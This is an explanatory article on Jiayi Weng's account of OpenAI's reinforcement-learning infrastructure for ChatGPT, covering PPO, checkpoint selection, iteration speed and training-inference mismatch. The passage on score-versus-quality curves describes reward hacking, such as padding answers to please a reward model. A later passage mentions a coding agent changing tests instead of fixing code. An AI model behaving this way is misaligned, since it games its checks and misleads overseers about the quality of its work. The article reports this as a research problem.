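# Jiayi Weng on building the reinforcement learning systems behind ChatGPT

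## Who Jiayi Weng is and what he has made public

Jiayi Weng (翁家翌) is an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2022, four months before the company released ChatGPT. He wrote much of the software that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and later models by reinforcement learning (RL), which means letting a model act, scoring the result and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI keeps that software private, and few of the people who built it have described the work at length, but Weng did so in a two-hour interview in Chinese in 2025. The part about OpenAI is available in rough English as WhynotTV Podcast's *Jiayi Weng on OpenAI & AI Infrastructure*. In it he explains how the system worked in 2022, what problems it had, and why he thinks the speed and correctness of such software matter more than clever algorithms.

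### One prompt through the training loop

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. It can then continue almost any passage, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions well. Post-training is all the training after this stage, and it is meant to make the model useful and well behaved. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, divides it into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it learns to produce answers that score highly under a model of human preferences. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program scores the answers by checking them, as it can with a sum or a piece of code. Weng's early work at OpenAI was on RLHF.

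Suppose the prompt asks the model to explain to a child why the sky is blue. The model generates several different answers, a step called sampling. A second model, the reward model, then scores each answer. People had earlier compared answers and picked the better ones, and the reward model learned from their choices to predict which answer people would prefer. A short answer about sunlight bouncing around in the air might get 1.4, and a correct answer full of details about wavelengths might get 0.3.

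Next the software changes the model so that answers like the first become more probable and answers like the second less so. In 2022 OpenAI did this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update moves the model. For each word of an answer, PPO compares the word's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once the ratio of new to old leaves a narrow band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, there is no further benefit to pushing it in the same direction. If the word "bounce" had a probability of 0.20 when the model wrote it, a round of updates gains nothing by raising it past 0.24. PPO has this limit because the scores are for the old model's answers, and they are a poor guide to a model that has changed a lot.

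The loop then starts again with new prompts and the changed model. The software periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and someone later has to decide which checkpoint is best. Infrastructure, which Weng calls "infra", is the software that runs sampling, scoring, training and evaluation across many processors. Weng counts as RL any process in which an environment gives feedback and something improves by repeating the cycle, so his definition covers far more than chat. For a chatbot, the environment is little more than the prompt.

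The term "post-training" came into use after the work it describes had begun. Weng recalls that when he arrived, his team was named RL and nobody yet distinguished pre-training from post-training. Lambert also traces the term to OpenAI and dates its first prominent public use to the release of GPT-4 in 2023.

### From open-source tools to OpenAI's credits

Weng was already known for building tools. He lists a bachelor's degree from Tsinghua University and a master's from Carnegie Mellon on his CV. He never considered a doctorate. He planned to use the master's as a springboard and to compete with PhD candidates with distinctive projects. One of these was Tianshou, a library of RL algorithms for the neural-network framework PyTorch. Another was EnvPool, which he and colleagues began at Sea AI Lab in Singapore in the summer of 2021. It runs many copies of a game or simulated robot in parallel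 so that the learning algorithm spends less time waiting.

Academic RL at the time focused on Atari video games and MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed figures learn to walk. Weng told WhynotTV Podcast that he began to wind down Tianshou in August 2022, a month after joining OpenAI, because it was still aimed at these toy benchmarks and he thought OpenAI's internal system was a better use of his time.

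Weng joined John Schulman's team, which was working on a successor to WebGPT, OpenAI's earlier model for browsing the web. Browsing required the model to use tools, which it did badly, so the team settled for solving conversation first, using RLHF. The rest of the company had not yet committed to the idea, and by Weng's account only his team was working on ChatGPT.

His CV lists what followed. The right-hand column keeps close to his own wording.

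| OpenAI release | What it was | Weng's stated part |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | the first public chatbot, November 2022 | initial release effort, "6th author" |
| GPT-4 | the next large model, 2023 | RL infrastructure author |
| GPT-4V | GPT-4 with image input | multimodal RL |
| GPT-4 Turbo | a cheaper GPT-4 | post-training |
| GPT-4o | a model for text, sound and images | post-training infrastructure lead |
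| o-series | models that reason at length before answering | post-training infrastructure |
| Operator | an agent that uses a web browser | early RL effort |
| GPT-4.5 | a larger general model | post-training |
| RFT | reinforcement fine-tuning, a way to adapt models by RL | core RL infrastructure author |
| GPT-5 | the 2025 flagship | post-training infrastructure |

These are his own descriptions, and he uses the word "lead" only once, for GPT-4o. OpenAI has confirmed his work on GPT-4, naming him "RL Infrastructure author" among 23 core contributors to reinforcement learning and alignment. It also credited him on data infrastructure, the flagship training runs and the post-training of the vision model.

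It is safer to say that Weng built "much of the software" for RL post-training at OpenAI than to repeat his claim in the interview that he set up all of the infrastructure. The same credits list Luke Metz as infrastructure lead for GPT-4 and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman as core infrastructure author, both within the RL group. Weng also describes a PPO system that was already in place when he arrived and was very hard to use.

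### Selling shovels

Weng says he chose to work on infrastructure because doing research does not attract him at all. He would rather "sell shovels", meaning build the tools other people use. He also set himself the goal of getting his name on OpenAI's blog as many times as possible. He reasoned that a researcher gets credit for one project at a time, while an infrastructure builder is credited on every release because everyone who trains a model uses the infrastructure.

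He used the same reasoning to choose which tool to build. Data loaders and storage systems are also necessary, but they are low-level components, and few colleagues see who made them. RL infrastructure is at the top of the stack, and researchers use it directly.

The long list of credits in the table above is good evidence that many teams depended on his software. It is weaker evidence of how much he improved any one model, since his strategy was to collect credits through wide use. He also has an obvious interest in the view that infrastructure matters most, though he plays down his own part in it. He told the interviewer that anyone with his working knowledge of the project could take over the job, and that it does not require exceptional intelligence.

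### How far the sources can be trusted

The Chinese show notes, WhynotTV Podcast's *翁家翌*, give timestamps for the whole conversation and introduce Weng with the terms reinforcement learning, post-training and infra, which he also accepts on air. The English text begins with the question about a PhD, which the notes place at just under 62 minutes, so it leaves out the first hour, including the history of Tianshou and the story of Weng's job interview with Schulman.

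An engineer made that English text with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and corrected some of it by hand, but many errors remain. For example, "closed source", *bìyuán* in Chinese, appears once as "B source". The most damaging errors affect the word Weng relies on most, *diédài* (迭代), which means "iterate". In the English text, he seems to talk constantly about how often a team can "stack" or "replace" in a given time. The errors probably come from similar sounds, since the first syllable of *diédài* sounds the same as a word for piling things up, and the whole word is close to *tìdài*, "replace".

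Bojie Li's *Insights from the Jiayi Weng Interview*, written in January 2026, supports this reading. Li worked from the Chinese, and he describes a curve of iterations against success rate where the machine text has "stack times." The same correction doesn't work for Weng's prediction that AI will replace researchers before it replaces infrastructure engineers, because Li's version also has "replace" there.

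Li's account can help confirm only what Weng said, because Li heard the same interview as everyone else. He paraphrases it, saying that he gives one passage "roughly", and adds his own opinions about where infrastructure is heading. Where his account and the transcript agree, it is fairly safe to conclude that Weng said it. There is little outside evidence on whether what Weng said was true of OpenAI.

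The remaining first-hand source is *Learning Beyond Gradients*, a May 2026 essay in which Weng has an AI system write game-playing programs. He published it as a personal view unrelated to any company's internal work, and it names no employer. His current position is unclear. The November 2025 version of his CV lists him at OpenAI. A short unsigned commentary on the essay, *Jiayi Weng* (2026), dated 10 May, calls him "former OpenAI" without giving evidence, and no public statement by Weng about leaving has been found.

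### Why there is no code, and his case for secrecy

The essay comes with scripts, logs and videos, and readers can rerun its experiments. The interview includes no code from OpenAI's system, measured speeds or bug counts, so listeners have to take Weng's word for its claims about the system. Weng knows there are limits on what he can disclose. When the host asked why he had not written a blog post in 2022 warning academics against toy benchmarks, he answered that OpenAI might have accused him of giving away secrets (the transcript has "secret agent"). When a question about post-training comes up in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, he says there is plenty of mature experience with it but declines to elaborate "for reasons".

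Weng spent his student years giving tools away, so this is an odd place for him to have ended up, and the host pressed him on it. Weng said that he still loves open source, but that for OpenAI it is a trade-off. Li's account of the argument is clearer than the transcript's. Its premises are that training the best models takes a great deal of money and that some people will always put profit first. If OpenAI released its best model, a rival could train it a little further, keep the result closed and collect the profits. OpenAI would then earn too little and attract too little investment to train the next one. If both premises hold, whoever has the best model must keep it closed, however good their intentions.

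OpenAI promised that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would benefit all of humanity. Weng splits that mission into building AGI and spreading the benefit, and he thinks cheap products spread it better than published models do. Anyone can open the free version of ChatGPT or talk to its voice mode, but most people would have no idea what to do with a file of model weights.

The host then made the best objection of the exchange. Secrecy might be reasonable if AGI were very close, and Weng agreed that it would be. But if AGI is still far off, an open OpenAI might reach it sooner, because outside programmers and researchers could find faults and suggest improvements. After thinking for a moment, Weng granted that this path exists and that there is a case for it. He then returned to the risk that a rival would take the work and keep it closed. If that left OpenAI unable to pay for its experiments,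 community feedback would not help it.

That reply holds only if the loss of money outweighs the gain in speed, and he gave no figures for either. Lambert, who works on open models and has the opposite leanings, supports the first premise. He told an audience at Cornell in November 2026 that complete post-training at the frontier was fast becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes. He also said that the open literature on post-training has had large gaps for years. Free access to a chatbot doesn't fill those gaps, because it lets more people use the technology without showing them how to build it. Weng had set out to close that kind of information gap as a student.

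DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that publishes its model weights, does not fit the argument easily. The host suggested that DeepSeek's example had led OpenAI to reconsider internally, and Weng agreed.

He spoke less guardedly about his own software. With unlimited resources and no worry about the company's survival, he said, he would "of course" be very happy to publish the RL infrastructure of the past few years. Schulman had once asked him whether he wanted to, and Weng advised against it for the company's sake. The story about the profiteering rival fits this case less well, because a competitor couldn't adjust and sell training software as it could a finished model. It would still need money, data and processors. But it would be able to run more experiments in the same time, and Weng considers that ability the most valuable thing a laboratory can have.

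## How the RLHF system worked and where it was hard

### The summer and autumn of 2022

ChatGPT began as a sequel to WebGPT. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained GPT-3 to answer long questions by searching the web in a text-only browser. The model first imitated people doing the task and then improved through human feedback. John Schulman, whose small RL team Weng joined, co-wrote the paper. According to Weng, the team turned to chat because the model had trouble with tools.

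Schulman told the story a little differently to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. He thought the next WebGPT should hold a conversation because people who ask one question usually want to ask another. His team built it on GPT-3.5, which finished training at the beginning of 2022, and worked on it for most of that year. It could still browse, but the team played this down because the model already had so much knowledge. Both reasons may be true. Schulman's dates suggest that the team had chosen conversation before Weng arrived, although Weng says "we" made the choice.

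Chat also made it easier to collect good training data. OpenAI's earlier models followed written instructions. Schulman said the people labelling their answers had only a vague idea of what a helpful completion was, but most people have some idea of how a helpful robot should talk. According to OpenAI's launch post, trainers talked with the chatbot and then ranked alternative versions of its messages. The reward model learned from these rankings, and OpenAI repeated the whole training process several times.

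Weng's account of the software is the most garbled part of the English transcript. It begins about 1 hour and 24 minutes into the recording, according to the WhynotTV Podcast show notes. In the English text he "first communicated with 4", meaning GPT-4. The Chinese was probably a phrase like *tiáotōng* (调通), to debug something until it runs, which shares its second syllable with the ordinary word for communicating. With that correction, by his account, GPT-3.5 ran on an old codebase with the awkward PPO system he found when he arrived. A new codebase was ready around August (the text has "August 24", which may not be a date). Weng connected a first version of PPO to it and ran it with GPT-4, he thinks in September. Someone named "4GRAG" in the transcript, probably Greg Brockman given his place in the GPT-4 credits, also wrote software that let RL use GPT-4's training system.

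Schulman's dates fit, since he told Patel GPT-4 finished training in August. He also said the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 came from the instruction-following group's software. Weng's run was therefore probably the first on the new code, not the first fine-tuning of GPT-4. He acknowledges other teams had already found many of the pitfalls.

It is less clear which code trained ChatGPT itself, a version of GPT-3.5. Weng agreed with the host's suggestion that RLHF had worked on GPT-4 before GPT-3.5. In that case the new code could have trained ChatGPT, but he doesn't say that it did. The launch credits confirm Weng's sixth place and list Schulman first and Barret Zoph second.

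### A launch to collect data

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his colleagues shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on more specialised products. They changed their minds in November, after those products failed to catch on inside the company.

Weng says the team launched ChatGPT to see whether it could collect real user data. He expected 10,000 or 20,000 users at first, then a decline, and the transcript seems to say that the team would have closed it after about five days if nobody was left. OpenAI (2022) similarly said publicly that it wanted to get feedback and learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses. When the host asks what the growth curve looked like, the English text has Weng answering "It's an index," but the Chinese word *zhǐshù* means both "index" and "exponential", so he probably meant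 that growth was exponential.

Other evidence confirms that the success was a surprise. Willison (2023) quotes an account of employees betting on how many users ChatGPT would have in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million within five days. Schulman had expected a following but nothing like mainstream popularity. According to Business Insider, Brockman recalled that the team expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4.

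Weng explains that he had watched the model improve gradually. It had helped him with a little code and then failed on other things, so he mostly noticed what it couldn't do. The people he showed it to hadn't seen any earlier versions and were astonished.

The data was valuable for training because real users write prompts that researchers wouldn't think of. Schulman told Patel that repeated rounds of releasing models and collecting new data were one reason later versions of GPT-4 were better than the first.

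### From slow games to a slow model

Weng had built EnvPool for RL in which the environment was the slow part. In an Atari game, the neural network that chooses each action is small and fast, and the software takes longer to compute what happens next. Researchers usually ran many copies of the game as separate Python processes and waited at each step for all of them to finish. EnvPool runs the copies in C++, a faster language, on a fixed set of threads. The learning program submits a batch of actions and gets results back as soon as enough copies have finished the step, while the slower ones keep running in the background.

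Weng, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *EnvPool*, measured the speeds on a machine with 256 processor cores:

| Method | Atari, frames per second | MuJoCo, physics steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Python processes | 71,943 | 163,656 |
| EnvPool, waiting for every copy | 427,851 | 949,787 |
| EnvPool, without waiting | 891,286 | 2,363,864 |
| The same, with a separate EnvPool for each group of cores | 1,069,922 | 3,134,287 |

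The best rates are 14.9 and 19.2 times those of the Python processes. These tests used random actions, with no network choosing moves or learning from them, so the gain in real training is smaller. With eight copies of the game Breakout, training time fell from 200 minutes, when the copies ran one after another, to about 73. If the time spent on the network stayed the same, running the game had taken at least 127 of the original 200 minutes.

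In RLHF the proportions are reversed. Weng told WhynotTV Podcast that the environment takes perhaps a few seconds to supply the prompts, while sampling and training can take hundreds or thousands of seconds, depending on the number of GPUs. In an invented example, prompts take 2 seconds, sampling 400 and training 200. Making the environment ten times faster would save 1.8 of the 602 seconds, or 0.3%, while doubling the speed of sampling would save 200 seconds, or 33%.

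Sampling is slow because a language model writes an answer one piece of a word at a time and has to run again for each piece. Training can process all the pieces of a finished answer together. The two jobs therefore need different optimisations. The sampling software also needs the new version of the model after each update. Weng says the difficulties that followed were about scale: using more GPUs, storing more data and optimising the whole loop.

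The work required knowledge of RL, machine-learning systems and how language models generate text, a combination Weng thinks students can't learn at university. He says he debugged from morning until he went to sleep, about six days a week. He once went to the emergency room with headaches, but the doctor found nothing wrong.

### When a higher score means a worse model

Weng told the host that the main challenge in getting RLHF to work was measuring performance, because nobody knew what good performance should look like.

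The reward model can't settle this, because it only imitates human judgement. People often prefer longer answers, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. A chatbot trained against it could then pad its explanation of the blue sky with more and more detail, and its score would rise as the answer became less useful to a child. Raising the score without raising the quality it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Weng describes the measured reward rising and then levelling off, while the real quality rises and then slowly falls.

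Schulman was studying the same problem at the time. Gao, Schulman and Hilton published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) a month before ChatGPT came out. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. Then they trained a language model to score well on a small reward model and used the gold model to check its answers.

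They measured how far training had moved the model by its KL divergence from the starting model. To calculate this, take an answer from the trained model, divide its probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average over many answers, and it is zero if the model hasn't changed. With *d* as its square root, the gold score R followed this formula for RL:

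R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The first describes the early gain, and the second describes how quickly reward hacking eats into it. The score peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72:

| Distance *d* | Gold score R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 0.00 |

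Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* is roughly proportional to training time. In this example, a run that lasted almost twice as long as it should, to *d* = 5, would lose 28% of the gain. A run 2.7 times the right length would lose all of it.

In their results, unlike in Weng's description, the score from the small reward model kept growing roughly in proportion to *d* instead of flattening. This may be because most of their runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Such a penalty can nearly stop a model from moving further, which would also level off its score. Weng doesn't say whether his runs had one. With either curve, the measured score doesn't show that the real quality has begun to fall.

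The same pattern has turned up in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in *direct alignment* methods, which learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted the results with half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far training should move a model given the amount of human data. In their law, the best possible gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved, or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies that more data raises the limit very slowly, by only about 12% when going from 10,000 comparisons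 to 100,000. It also implies that moving the model further than the data supports risks reward hacking for no gain.

### Choosing a checkpoint by trying it

Weng's team couldn't draw the true curve because they had no gold score. They built tests in which the model generated answers to benchmark questions, and used the results as a minimum bar. (The transcript says a benchmark is "just a tree", which is probably a mishearing of "threshold".) A checkpoint that passed was acceptable, but the scores varied too much from run to run to rank the passing checkpoints.

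If a model scores 70% on a benchmark of 200 questions, chance alone gives that score a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so another checkpoint that scores 73% might be no better.

So the team talked to the model themselves, then found more people to try it and had everyone vote. When the host remarked that they were still using human feedback to evaluate RLHF, Weng said there was no other way at the time. Voting is also noisy. It takes nearly 400 independent votes to distinguish a 55% preference from a tie with the usual 95% confidence, so a few dozen colleagues could only have detected large differences.

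That may have been enough. Weng says they didn't spend much time choosing checkpoints, and the formula suggests why they didn't need to. In the example above, any checkpoint between d = 2 and d = 4 is within 10% of the best. Checkpoints near the peak are hard to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one does little harm. Going far past the peak is the serious mistake, and people who talk to the model are likely to notice it.

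Since then, researchers have used AI models to make some of the comparisons between answers. The 2024 work on direct alignment used GPT-4 to judge which answers were better, an option Weng's team didn't have. This makes thousands of comparisons affordable, but GPT-4's judgments are another approximation of human preference, and a model can learn to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly even when people wouldn't.

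A bigger change is the move to tasks with answers that a program can check. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* reports that RL on language models has worked best in areas such as mathematics and coding, where success is clearly defined. In those areas, a team can compare two checkpoints by counting how many new problems each one solves. This method doesn't help with the kind of answer ChatGPT was first trained to give. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called the reward model "just a vibe check" in 2024 and asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article.

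### Whether agents are the same problem

Weng says that training an agent is essentially the same as training a chatbot. An agent takes several actions, such as opening web pages or running programs, before it finishes a task, but in his view this only adds a few steps and makes the environment more varied. Bojie Li's *Insights from the Jiayi Weng Interview* gives the same account but adds that trial and error is very expensive for agents.

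He is right about the algorithm. PPO needs the text the model wrote, the probability of each word and a score, and it works the same way whether the score arrives after one message or after forty actions. Learning is harder with forty actions because one score covers many more decisions.

The environment can be much slower. Suppose each attempt in the earlier example also runs a program's tests 30 times, at 20 seconds each. The environment would then take 600 seconds, next to 400 for sampling and 200 for training. Making it ten times faster would save 45% of the step, compared with 0.3% before. The environment would be the bottleneck again, as it was in games, but EnvPool would be little help. Someone has to rewrite an environment in C++ before EnvPool can speed it up, and a laboratory can't do that with somebody else's website.

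Attempts also vary in length. One agent may finish in five minutes while another needs an hour, and if the software waits for both, the processors working on the first sit idle. The EnvPool measurements give some idea of how much waiting slows things down. Not waiting for the slowest copy doubled the Atari rate, even though every copy was running the same game.

If training doesn't wait for slow attempts, the model will have changed by the time they finish, and their scores will belong to an older version. Weng and colleagues warned in 2022 that faster environments would make this problem severe and that researchers would need algorithms that learn better from old data. Discarding the slow attempts would avoid the problem, but the model would then learn mostly from tasks that finish quickly.

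Agents also change the measurement problem. Many of their tasks have a result a program can check, which makes checkpoints easier to compare, but agents also have more ways to get a high score without doing the task properly. Schulman told Patel that RLHF trains a chatbot only to write a message people will approve of, whereas a model that takes many steps with tools might have an incentive to do strange things on the way to its result. A coding agent, for example, could change the tests instead of fixing the program.

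## Why he puts iteration speed and bug fixing first

### Cheap ideas and correct tests

Weng told WhynotTV Podcast that the biggest bottleneck in post-training is infrastructure throughput, meaning how many bugs a team can fix in a given time and how many iterations it can complete correctly. An iteration is one round of trying something, looking at the result and deciding what to try next. He said the rest was not important.

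Weng argues that ideas are easy to come up with. Researchers think of them in conversation, and an AI model can produce more. But an idea becomes research only when someone tests it, and the test is informative only if the software runs it correctly. A team's output therefore depends on how many correct tests it can run in a week, and that depends mostly on engineering.

That is why he now rates engineering above research skill. He quoted a colleague, who has a doctoral background in RL and is known for a popular RL framework, as saying that it is harder to teach a researcher engineering than to teach an engineer research. Weng limits this view to the present, because when he was a student it was hard to say which skill mattered more, so he tried to be good at both.

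He credits three colleagues from Google with bringing this way of working to the RL team. The transcript gives only their first names, Barret, Luke and Liam, which match Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Liam Fedus. Before that, he says, OpenAI felt like a big laboratory, where many people had good enough research sense to point out a direction. The host recalled a chart from Google that plotted success rate against the number of iterations in a given time. Weng said RL follows the same curve, because a learner that keeps trying eventually reaches its goal. The host suggested that better infrastructure takes a team from 30 iterations a week to 300, and Weng answered "Yes. Almost.", but neither man offered a measurement.

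### What the arithmetic assumes

An invented example shows how much speed could matter. Suppose each idea has a chance *p* = 2% of working and the tests are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* tests is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Case | Chance per test | Tests a week | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 30 | 45% |
| Ten times the speed | 2% | 300 | 99.8% |
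| A bug hides half the good ideas | 1% | 30 | 26% |
| Better judgement about what to test | 6% | 30 | 84% |

The bug's damage goes beyond the drop to 26%, because the team will reject a good idea and may never go back to it.

The last row is a problem for Weng's argument. When successes are rare, the result depends almost entirely on the number of tests multiplied by the chance that each one works. A team whose ideas work 2% of the time would need about 92 tests to reach 84%. Tripling the chance that each idea works therefore helps about as much as tripling the speed, so his conclusion follows only if teams differ more in speed than in judgement.

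Weng says that anyone who works in a field for long enough develops a sense of which directions are good, and that companies already employ people who have it. If every serious laboratory therefore has similar judgement, speed determines which does best. But he makes an exception for "Alec", evidently Alec Radford, who has worked on the GPT models since the first one. Weng thinks it is more useful for Radford to sit and think than for an ordinary PhD to do so. If a few people are that much better at choosing what to test, a laboratory that employs one has an advantage that others would struggle to match with faster software.

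The example also assumes that the 300th idea is as likely to work as the first, but a sensible team tests its best ideas first. If the first 30 have a 2% chance each and the other 270 only 0.5%, a team that works ten times as fast has an 86% chance of finding at least one that works, instead of 99.8%. That is still well above 45%, but only slightly above the 84% chance that the team with good judgement had with 30 tests.

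### Bugs as the explanation for everything

Weng said that if a team fixed all its bugs, it might not need to change the algorithm, and the results would be very good. Bojie Li's *Insights from the Jiayi Weng Interview* reports that he said OpenAI had not fully scaled up its existing methods because the infrastructure still had too many bugs.

The host asked whether bugs also explained why Meta's Llama models had failed to match GPT. "Maybe. I don't know," Weng replied, adding that he might guess so. This is the weakest of his claims, because he had no inside knowledge of Meta's software.

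He doesn't describe any specific bugs from OpenAI's system. Since August 2025, however, outside researchers have studied one family of faults in detail. These faults make the software that samples answers disagree with the software that trains on them, even though both run the same model.

### The same model with two sets of probabilities

Most RL systems use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute the updates. Mathematically, both do the same calculation, but rounding can make their results differ. In BF16, the 16-bit number format most laboratories use for training, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Suppose one program adds 0.003 to 1 twice. Each sum rounds back down to 1. If the other program adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives a sum that rounds up to 1.0078.

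The two programs add numbers in different orders because each splits the work across the processor in whatever way is fastest for its own job, sampling or training. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) also lists differences in the precision of the numbers, where each program rounds them, and the low-level routines that do the arithmetic.

A language model has dozens of layers, and each works on the output of the one before, so small differences can grow. The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of many subnetworks, or "experts". *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tiny rounding difference can make the two programs choose different experts, after which every later layer works with different numbers.

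The resulting probabilities are usually still close. But Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), who drew attention to the problem that August, found tokens with a probability of 1 in the sampling program and 0 in the training program.

This matters because the update relies on each word turning up as often as the training program's probabilities imply. Take the explanation of the blue sky again, and suppose the next word can be only "bounce" or "scatter", with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80 in the training program. Both lead to equally good answers with a score of 1, so the model has no reason to change. Each time "bounce" appears, the update pushes the model towards it by 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Each time "scatter" appears, the update pushes the model away from "bounce" by 0.20. If "bounce" appears 20% of the time, the pushes cancel:

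0.20 × 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.20 = 0

Now suppose the sampling program actually picks "bounce" 30% of the time:

0.30 × 0.80 − 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.10

The model learns to prefer "bounce" even though the scores don't favour it. If both answers had scored −1, it would have learned to avoid the word. Training systems usually subtract the average score for a prompt, but that doesn't remove the error. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) point out in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the expected score can still be above average partway through a promising answer and below average after a mistake.

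Yao and colleagues corrected the update with *importance sampling*, which multiplies each push by the training program's probability divided by the sampling program's. In the example, the weights are 0.20/0.30 for "bounce" and 0.80/0.70 for "scatter", and the pushes cancel again. A weight becomes very large when the sampling program picks a word that it gave a very low probability but the training program did not. Yao and colleagues therefore capped the weights, which keeps training steadier but brings back some of the error.

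### What fixing it gained

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the cleanest test. It introduces VeXact, a sampling program whose probabilities match the training program's to the last bit. It then compares two training runs of a mixture-of-experts model on mathematics problems, one using VeXact and the other using vLLM, a widely used sampling program. The mismatch was the only difference between the runs.

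| | vLLM at its best | vLLM at the end | VeXact at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in training | 0.574 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
| Reward on separate competition problems | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |

PPO's limit on the size of updates did not solve the problem. In a smaller model trained with a related method with the same kind of limit, the reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact, but with vLLM it fell to about 0.4 in one version and almost to zero in another. During the first 700 steps of the run that later collapsed, the reward was already falling, but the usual measure of how far the model had moved looked normal. A team watching that measure could easily have blamed the idea it was testing. Weng's argument depends on this kind of failure, in which the software runs without crashing but leads researchers to the wrong conclusion about an idea.

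In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried a much simpler fix. Several of them worked at Sea AI Lab, where Weng had begun EnvPool. They replaced BF16 with FP16, an older 16-bit format with eight times finer steps but a smaller range. In the earlier sum, both orders of addition give 1.0059 in FP16. Laboratories had preferred BF16 because its wide range makes the first stage of training more stable. Qi and colleagues argue that by the time RL begins, the model's numbers have settled and precision matters more. The change took a few lines of code and made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

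To test this, they collected 1,460 math problems that a small model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound method should be able to bring the model close to 100% on these problems.

| Method | Best accuracy in training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, no correction | 73% or 84%, depending on the software library | collapsed |
| BF16, correction for each token | 82% or 88% | collapsed |
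| BF16, correction for each whole answer | 95% | stable but slow |
| FP16, basic algorithm | 99% | stable |

With FP16, the differences between the algorithms almost disappeared. This result is the best published support for Weng's remark that the algorithm might need no change. But it comes from problems chosen to be solvable by the model, so it can't show whether a better algorithm would help with harder ones.

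The cause is also still disputed. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) attributes another fault to the number format: small updates are lost to rounding. One of the papers it cites instead treats the mismatch as an optimization problem and fixes it by scheduling the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. If that is right, changing the algorithm can solve some of the problems that Weng assigns to bug fixing.

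### When speed causes the error

Rounding is only one way for the two programs to disagree. Li and colleagues list five:

| What differs | How it happens | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | the sampling program is still using an older copy of the model | update it more often |
| Arithmetic | the programs round or add differently | matching routines or finer precision |
| Reported probabilities | the sampling program reports different probabilities from those it used to choose words | report the ones it used |
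| Tokens | software turns the answer into text and back, and splits it differently | pass on the original tokens |
| Choice of answers | the software filters answers by score or postpones long ones | choose answers without regard to the outcome |

The last three are close to ordinary bugs, and a careful engineer can remove them. The first two result partly from efforts to increase speed. Letting the sampling program continue with an older model keeps the processors busy, and low-precision arithmetic makes them faster. VeXact produces an exact match but runs somewhat slower. Qi and colleagues also stopped the collapse by sampling in 32-bit precision, but that made sampling almost three times slower. Weng wants iterations to be both fast and correct, but here a team has to trade some of one for more of the other.

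A team that accepts some mismatch for speed needs an algorithm that tolerates the mismatch. Li and colleagues trained a small model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. Its accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5% with a matching, up-to-date sampling program. They then tried a low-precision sampling program and, separately, one that used the original model for all 40 training steps.

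| Correction | Accuracy with low precision | Accuracy with an old model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Subtracting the average false push | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Importance sampling as well | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Subtracting the average false push (0.10 in the "bounce" example) fully repaired the damage from low precision but not the damage from an old model. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered a lot. But no correction for the old model came close to 46.5%, so fixing the cause was better where possible.

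### Which choices raise the ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared many design choices in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They separated how quickly a method improves from how good it can eventually get. If R is the share of problems the model solves after an amount of computing C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start, their curve is:

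R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computing needed for half the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is.

One of the largest effects came from fixing a mismatch between the two programs. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, had traced most of the mismatch to the model's last layer and fixed it by using 32-bit numbers there. When Khatri and colleagues made the same change to an 8-billion-parameter model, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Running experiments twice as fast would not have raised that ceiling without the fix.

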